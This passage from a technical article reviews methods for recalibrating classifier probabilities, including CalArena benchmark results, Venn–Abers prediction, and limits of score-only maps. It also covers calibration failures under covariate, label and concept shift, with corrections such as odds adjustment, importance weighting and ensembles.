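*CalArena*, from May 2026, is the largest comparison so far in this literature, with nearly 2,000 experiments. Berta and colleagues summarized the changes in Brier score as win rates. A method's win rate is the share of its competitors that it beats, averaged over experiments.

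With two classes, the three best methods were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on logits and beta calibration. All three apply a sigmoid to a simple function of the log probabilities. Quadratic scaling adds a squared logit term to Platt's formula, which appears in the derivation when the two classes' scores have different variances. On two-class image classifiers, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score by 0.034 when applied to logits but by only 0.011 when applied to probabilities.

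With more classes, the average results were as follows. Positive numbers are improvements.

| Method | Older tabular models (520 experiments) | Newer tabular models (84) | Image models (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 0.02 | 5.17 |
| Vector scaling | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.83 |
| Platt scaling, one-versus-rest | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.52 |
| Isotonic regression, one-versus-rest | 0.45 | −0.06 | 4.16 |
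| Temperature scaling | 0.41 | −0.02 | 4.09 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | −0.04 | −0.06 | −10.12 |
| Histogram binning, equal counts | −4.39 | −1.81 | −5.10 |

*Average reduction in Brier score, multiplied by 100*

Berta and colleagues say Dirichlet calibration barely improves on temperature scaling, but its average results in the table were worse on two of the three benchmarks, and much worse on images.

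*CalArena* fits every method to probabilities, so three methods in the table, matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration and structured matrix scaling, use the same formula, softmax(W ln q + b), and differ only in the penalty. Structured matrix scaling penalizes the diagonal weights, the off-diagonal weights and the offsets separately, and sets the strength of each penalty from the number of classes and calibration cases. These penalties moved the formula from last place to first on image models.

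The comparison is somewhat unfair to Dirichlet calibration, because Berta and colleagues ran every method with fixed settings, whereas Kull and colleagues had tuned λ and μ for each model. Berta and colleagues also invented structured matrix scaling and quadratic scaling, and had already tested them on predictions from the same collection of older tabular models. I would therefore trust the general pattern more than the exact order at the top. Vector scaling and Platt scaling on logits, which are much older, come close behind.

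Starting from probabilities could have put some methods at a disadvantage, because the softmax removes any constant added to all the logits. Berta and colleagues checked this on the image models and found no significant loss. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, vector scaling did much worse with the raw logits, probably because its class multipliers also act on that constant.

### Why the studies disagree

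Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In Guo and colleagues' results for CIFAR-100, histogram binning beats isotonic regression on ECE but does worse on log loss and accuracy. *CalArena* reports a more extreme case, in which equal-count binning ranked first of twenty entries on ECE and last on the Brier score for the older tabular models on two-class problems.

On ImageNet, one-versus-rest binning with ten equal-count bins improved ECE by 2.8 percentage points, almost as much as temperature scaling, but accuracy fell by 74 points. Accuracy fell because the bins are much larger than the classes. Each class accounts for about 0.1% of the images, but its top bin holds 10% of them, so the bin's output can't be much above 1% even if it contains every image of the class. A score of 0.99 therefore drops to about 0.01 or less. A typical image is in the top bin for around 100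 classes, and the binned scores no longer show which of them the network preferred.

The ranking also depends on the number of classes. On tabular datasets with three classes, structured matrix scaling lost more often than it won against the best one-versus-rest method, which fits a smooth curve called a spline. It won more often than it lost once the benchmark also included datasets with four, five and six classes. At 1,000 classes, the matrix methods would need about a million parameters, and Berta and colleagues found them too slow to run. Ensemble temperature scaling performed best on ImageNet. It averages the temperature-scaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes.

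### A check on tabular data

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested five recalibration methods on 21 classifiers for two-class tabular data. They didn't include temperature scaling or any of the matrix methods. Beta calibration did well again, lowering log loss by 13.7% on average. It improved log loss in 67% of cases, compared with only half for Platt scaling.

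Venn–Abers prediction had the best average result, a reduction of 14.2%. It is a variant of isotonic regression that runs the fit twice for each new case, once with the case added to the calibration set with label 0 and once with label 1. It then combines the two outputs, p₀ and p₁, into one probability, p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁). In the earlier eight-case example, isotonic regression assigned a probability of 0 to a score of 0.15. For the same score, Venn–Abers gets p₀ = 0 and p₁ = 0.5, and reports 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33.

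*CalArena* ranks these methods differently. On newer tabular models with two classes, Platt scaling on logits lowered the Brier score by 0.0025, compared with 0.0016 for Venn–Abers. The rankings may differ partly because of the input to Platt scaling. Manokhin and Grønhaug point to scikit-learn's implementation, which works on probabilities, and that version also did poorly in *CalArena*.

Manokhin and Grønhaug also found that several of the strongest models, including the boosted-tree program CatBoost, did better without any recalibration. But they took the calibration set out of the training data, so the recalibrated models had less data to train on. The experiment can't separate the effect of that loss from the effect of recalibration, which weakens the evidence against recalibration. *CalArena* avoids this problem by applying every method to the same fixed predictions. It still found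 gains close to zero for the newer tabular models on problems with more than two classes, so strong models may have little left to correct.

For two classes, Platt scaling on logits or beta calibration is a sensible first choice. With a handful of classes, vector scaling or a well-regularized matrix method is worth trying, and with hundreds, temperature scaling is hard to beat by much. Any comparison should include the uncorrected scores and use log loss or the Brier score on fresh data. This evidence doesn't cover language models, which *CalArena* leaves for future work.

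### What no map of the score can fix

Even a perfectly fitted recalibration map may not help with a decision that depends only on how predictions rank by confidence. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, using MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They wanted a language model to answer only the questions it was likely to get right, with a target of 75% accuracy on those it answered. One model, trained only to give correct answers, nearly always stated a very high confidence. Even when it answered only the validation questions on which its confidence was 1.0, its accuracy was 66.6%.

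Temperature scaling compressed the stated confidences into the range from 0.38 to 0.62. Each answer had a single confidence number, and the scaling kept those numbers in the same order, so the most confident answers were the same as before and the best accuracy stayed at 66.6%. The new confidences were more realistic, since none was high enough to suggest that 75% accuracy was achievable. But improving the selection of answers required different training. When Luo and colleagues rewarded the model for ranking its right answers above its wrong ones, it reached 78.9% accuracy on the 3% of test questions it answered.

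A related limit applies when different kinds of input get the same score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, built an artificial dataset with three clusters of inputs. The model's log odds were correct in one cluster, too high by 1 in another and too low by 1 in the third. An input with a score of 0.5 therefore has a true probability of 0.5, 0.27 or 0.73, depending on its cluster. If the clusters are equally common, these average to 0.5 and the score looks perfectly calibrated. A recalibration map that uses only the score can't separate the clusters, so its best output is still 0.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.25 on these inputs. A method that also used the cluster could reach 0.21.

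Finding such groups requires looking at the inputs themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained a small network to place inputs with similar errors close together, then averaged the errors among neighbours. On the artificial data, the estimated errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, although the method had no access to the cluster labels. They also applied it to twelve language models on four benchmarks and found hidden groups in many, but not all, of the model-benchmark combinations. Where the groups were pronounced, correcting each region separately reduced calibration errors that remained after temperature scaling and isotonic regression.

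## Why does recalibration fail when the data change?

A calibration map is fitted to how often predictions with each score are correct in one mix of cases. If the mix changes, that frequency can change too, even if the model and the map do not. Researchers call a difference between the fitting data and later data a distribution shift. The right response depends on what has changed.

### When the inputs change

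Suppose a model gives the score 0.8 to cases from two groups, and is right on 90% of those in the first group and 70% of those in the second. If the calibration set contains equal numbers of these cases from each group, the model is right on 80% of them, so the recalibration map leaves the score unchanged. If the first group later supplies only 10% of the cases with this score, the model is right on 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.9 · 0.7 = 72% of them, so 0.8 is too high.

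Under covariate shift, some inputs become more common and others rarer, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. If the errors of hidden groups cancel out in the calibration set, they stop cancelling once the groups' proportions change.

New inputs may also be of a kind missing from the calibration set, such as unfamiliar breeds given to a classifier that sorts animals by species. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on unseen subtypes of familiar classes. On one dataset, temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.4% for the subtypes in the calibration set, but only from 21.7% to 17.8% for the unseen ones.

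### When the class frequencies change

Suppose a hospital calibrates a model in a specialist clinic where half the patients have a certain disease, then uses it for general screening, where 10% do. A patient who gets a calibrated 0.8 in the clinic should get only 0.31 in the screening programme. With π for the share of positive cases, the correction is

new odds = old odds · [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

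The old odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. The class odds fall from 1 to 1/9, so the new odds are 4/9, which is a probability of 4/13 = 0.31.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. A patient's odds of disease given their test results are the class odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common those results are among sick people than among healthy ones. The ratio here is 4, and it stays the same as long as sick patients have the same distribution of test results in both places and healthy patients do too. This assumption defines label shift. It would fail if screening found mostly early, mild cases.

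*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) derives a partial check for label shift. If only the class frequencies have changed, a random positive case is as likely as before to outscore a random negative one. If that probability has changed, something other than the class frequencies must have changed.

The correction adds the same constant to every logit, here ln(1/9) = −2.20. Platt scaling can do this through its offset, but temperature scaling can't. With more than two classes, the correction multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then divides by the sum of these products, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) describes.

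### When the relation between input and label changes

A hospital might lower the blood-sugar level at which it diagnoses diabetes. The patients, their test results and the model's scores would stay the same, but some patients who used to count as healthy would now count as diabetic. This is often called concept shift, and it can't be detected from the inputs alone.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) give an extreme example. Half the cases have a score of 0.25 and half have 0.75, and both scores are calibrated. In the new data, cases scored 0.25 are positive 75% of the time and cases scored 0.75 are positive 25% of the time. The scores have the same distribution and half of all cases are still positive, but every probability is now wrong by 0.5.

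They also prove that no method can guarantee to fix calibration using unlabelled new data without assuming something about how the data changed. Suppose all the new cases look identical, and the true frequency of the outcome is 0.25 in one possible world and 0.75 in another. The unlabelled data are the same in both worlds, so any method must output the same number in both, and even the safest choice, 0.5, is off by 0.25 in each.

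### The first large test

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues measured how much these problems matter in practice. They trained image classifiers and fitted a temperature on clean photographs, then tested the result on 80 distorted versions of the test set, covering 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. They also tested ensembles, which averaged the probabilities of ten separately trained networks. On Criteo, a dataset for predicting clicks on online adverts, they created the shift by replacing some categorical inputs with random values.

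| ECE on shifted data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ten classes), lower quartile | 0.057 | 0.022 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Criteo, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

In this study's image results, temperature scaling still helped under shift, although people often cite the study as proof that it fails. Under strong distortion, the corrected networks became badly calibrated but were still better calibrated than the uncorrected ones, and at the lower quartile on CIFAR-10 temperature scaling beat the ensemble. On Criteo, temperature scaling increased the error and slightly raised the median Brier score, from 0.385 to 0.391.

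### When the correction points the wrong way

Accuracy usually falls faster than confidence when inputs become unfamiliar, so a shift tends to push models towards overconfidence. Whether a correction then helps depends largely on its direction. In these invented examples, both models' confidence stays the same after the shift while their accuracy falls:

| | Raw confidence | Corrected confidence | Accuracy before shift | Accuracy after shift | Raw error after shift | Corrected error after shift |
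|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident model | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Underconfident model | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Recalibration still helps the overconfident model after the shift, although the correction is too small. The underconfident model's confidence was originally below its accuracy, and that gap would have offset nearly all of the fall in accuracy, but recalibration removed it.

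The networks in the 2019 image tests were overconfident, but Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several newer image models are underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly but had an ECE of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. Temperature scaling cut this to 0.016. On distorted photographs, the newer models' ECE without temperature scaling fell as the distortion grew stronger, because the shift towards overconfidence offset their initial underconfidence.

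For EVA, another newer model, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at the second-strongest level of distortion and by 0.034 at the strongest. Three methods more flexible than temperature scaling, including a form of isotonic regression, also worsened EVA's calibration at both levels. Temperature scaling worsened it on photographs without artificial distortion too, in a new set collected by ImageNet's original procedure. On that set, temperature scaling still improved ConvNeXt's calibration, but it worsened ConvNeXt's calibration on photographs chosen because an older network misclassifies them.

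The age of a model's design doesn't determine whether its calibration error rises as images become more distorted. When Hekler and colleagues retrained the same designs on images of skin lesions, the error again rose with distortion, even for the newer designs. They attribute the difference to training, especially pretraining on huge numbers of images similar to the test images.

Recalibration may also fail when a model is already well calibrated on familiar data, because the fitted correction is then small. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial photographs, fitting each temperature on 400 clear images. When they added simulated cloud at the third of five levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. Temperature scaling did not reduce the average ECE on these cloudy images, which went from 0.400 to 0.403 for models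 pretrained on satellite or aerial images and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose models. On clear images, both groups had an ECE below 0.04 before scaling, so the fitted temperatures presumably changed the models' confidence very little.

Better probabilities alone would not have fixed these models, because their scores had also become much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. As the cloud thickened, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions soon produced almost no gain in accuracy.

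### Recalibrating language models that grade answers

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade the answers of another. Afrin and Shihab asked eight small open models to state the probability that an answer was correct, in eight domains including mathematics, coding and summarization. They fitted each correction on 24 answers from one domain and tested it on 24 from another, which gave 448 combinations of judge, source domain and target domain. They counted a correction as harmful if its Brier score on the target domain was worse than that of the uncorrected probabilities.

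| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, one source domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, all domains except the target | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, one source domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, source cases weighted to resemble the target | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, then a correction for class frequencies | +0.023 | 49% |
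| Temperature scaling, 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling, 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% |

Platt scaling probably did worse than temperature scaling because its offset carries the source domain's success rate over to the target domain. In about a fifth of the fits to source data, the slope fell to almost zero, so Platt scaling gave every answer nearly the same probability.

The improvements are large partly because the raw scores were so poor. Their average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 0.5, and even the best correction in the table lowers the average only to 0.243.

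Among the stronger judges, four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a Brier score of 0.299 before recalibration. Platt scaling fitted on another domain made them worse in 55% of cases, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 target labels improved their score by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Platt scaling worsened its score by 0.052 when fitted on another domain and improved it by the same amount when fitted on target labels. This result is only suggestive, since it comes from one such judge and 56 combinations, but it fits the pattern in image models, where a misplaced correction can do more harm when the raw probabilities are better.

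The difference in the rate of correct answers between the two domains did not reliably predict the effect of Platt scaling. In the main experiment, the correlation between the two was 0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero, and it dropped to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers.

### New labels from the target data

Refitting the map on labelled cases from the new data requires no assumption about what has changed. The cases need to be a representative sample, and the map needs refitting if the data change again. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, so a few labels can be enough to improve calibration, though 16 won't give a precise estimate.

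In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) shows how much recalibration depends on having labels from the shifted data. Graph neural networks classify the points of a graph, such as the users of a social network, partly from their neighbours. Bahi added noise to the inputs of five real graphs. Fitting a single temperature with labels from each noisy graph brought its ECE to between 0.007 and 0.024. On one graph, the temperature fitted on the original data raised the ECE from 0.145 to 0.206.

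Bahi also tried recalibrating without labels. The method estimated the model's new accuracy from its confidence and the stability of its predictions, then chose the temperature that made average confidence match that estimate. On one graph, it estimated 81% accuracy when the true accuracy was 38%, and the ECE rose from 0.085 to 0.432.

Retraining the model is also worth considering when new labels are available, since recalibration can't restore lost refinement. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) examined text classifiers applied to new social-media platforms. With a few hundred labelled posts from the new platform, retraining recovered the ability to tell the classes apart much better than recalibration did. The paper recommends temperature scaling where retraining would take too much computing power.

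### Correcting for new class frequencies

The odds formula needs no new labels if the new class frequencies are known, for instance from a health survey. It assumes label shift and a model already calibrated on the old data. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that, under label shift, the best recalibration map for the new data is the best map for the old data followed by the frequency correction.

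If the new frequencies are unknown, a method that Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker proposed in 2002 can estimate them from unlabelled cases. It averages the model's probabilities on the new data, treats the average as the new share of positives, corrects the probabilities with the odds formula, and repeats. Suppose the clinic's model outputs only 0.8 or 0.2, and 26% of people at the screening get 0.8. The first average is 0.36, the next two are 0.27 and 0.22, and the estimates settle at the true value, 0.10. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) found that this method works very well on modern neural networks, provided they are recalibrated first.

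When Afrin and Shihab simulated a pure change in class frequencies for language-model judges, correcting with estimated class frequencies lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and correcting with the true frequencies lowered it to 0.173. Between real domains, where the assumption is false, the same method was the only one that made results worse on average.

### Weighting the calibration cases

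Under covariate shift, one can reuse the old labels by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new data. The weight of an input is its frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the calibration set. In the example with two groups, the first group's share falls from 50% to 10%, so its weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the second group's weight is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted accuracy is 0.5 · 0.2 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 1.8 · 0.7 = 0.72, which equals the accuracy on the new data. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves more generally that, with the right weights, the loss on the old cases equals the expected loss on the new ones.

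The right weights for photographs or text are unknown, so another model has to estimate them. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives an input a 90% chance of being new, the weight is 0.9/0.1 = 9. A few examples with very large weights can then dominate the fit, and weighting doesn't help with new inputs that have no counterpart in the calibration set.

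The second problem explains the judges' results. In a simulation designed so that weighting should matter, it reduced the average Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, almost exactly the score achieved with the true weights. Between real domains, the classifier usually separated the two sets of questions perfectly, which left no overlap for weighting to use. Once Afrin and Shihab had capped the extreme weights, the rest were nearly equal, so weighting made no difference.

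### Calibrating on altered or mixed data

Another approach is to make the calibration set more varied before the shift happens. *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift* (2021) fits a single temperature on several domains at once, because a mixture of domains is more likely to overlap with the later data. For the judges, pooling domains gave a better average result than using a single source, but it harmed slightly more of the individual cases.

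In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on natural shifts. They trained 420 models on eight tasks in which the test images differed from the training images in, for example, hospital scanner, tissue stain or camera location. For single models, the most effective step was to add photographs of textures unrelated to any of the tasks to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary images. The textures presumably helped because the models were too confident on images that belong to none of their classes, which made the fitted correction lower confidence more.

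With these images, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a newer method designed for shifts, but calibration on familiar data often got worse. This would be expected if the correction simply lowers the model's confidence. The choice therefore depends on how likely a shift is.

### Ensembles

Separately trained networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, so averaging their probabilities lowers the confidence on those inputs. This gives ensembles an advantage over a fixed recalibration map, because the adjustment depends on the input. Ovadia and colleagues got most of the benefit with only five networks, but you still have to train and run all five.

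Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of three networks improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data. Applying temperature scaling to the average was often better on familiar data, but applying it to each network before averaging gave lower errors on shifted data, probably because recalibrating the average on familiar data undoes the reduction in confidence that averaging provides. Texture images helped single models but often made ensembles worse. The best results overall came from ensembles of networks that started from large pretrained models, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each network before averaging.

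Ensembles removed only part of the error on the cloudy satellite images. For one model, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the third level of cloud but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. Lehmann and colleagues also tried replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process, a model that represents uncertainty about its own fitted function. This roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

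Other researchers change the training itself. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) remove fine detail from some training images so that the network relies more on shapes, and block any training step that would worsen calibration on the unaltered images. This reduced a variant of ECE by 40% on microscope images of tissue. The method needs no data from the target, and one can still recalibrate the finished model, but someone who only has access to a model's scores cannot use it.
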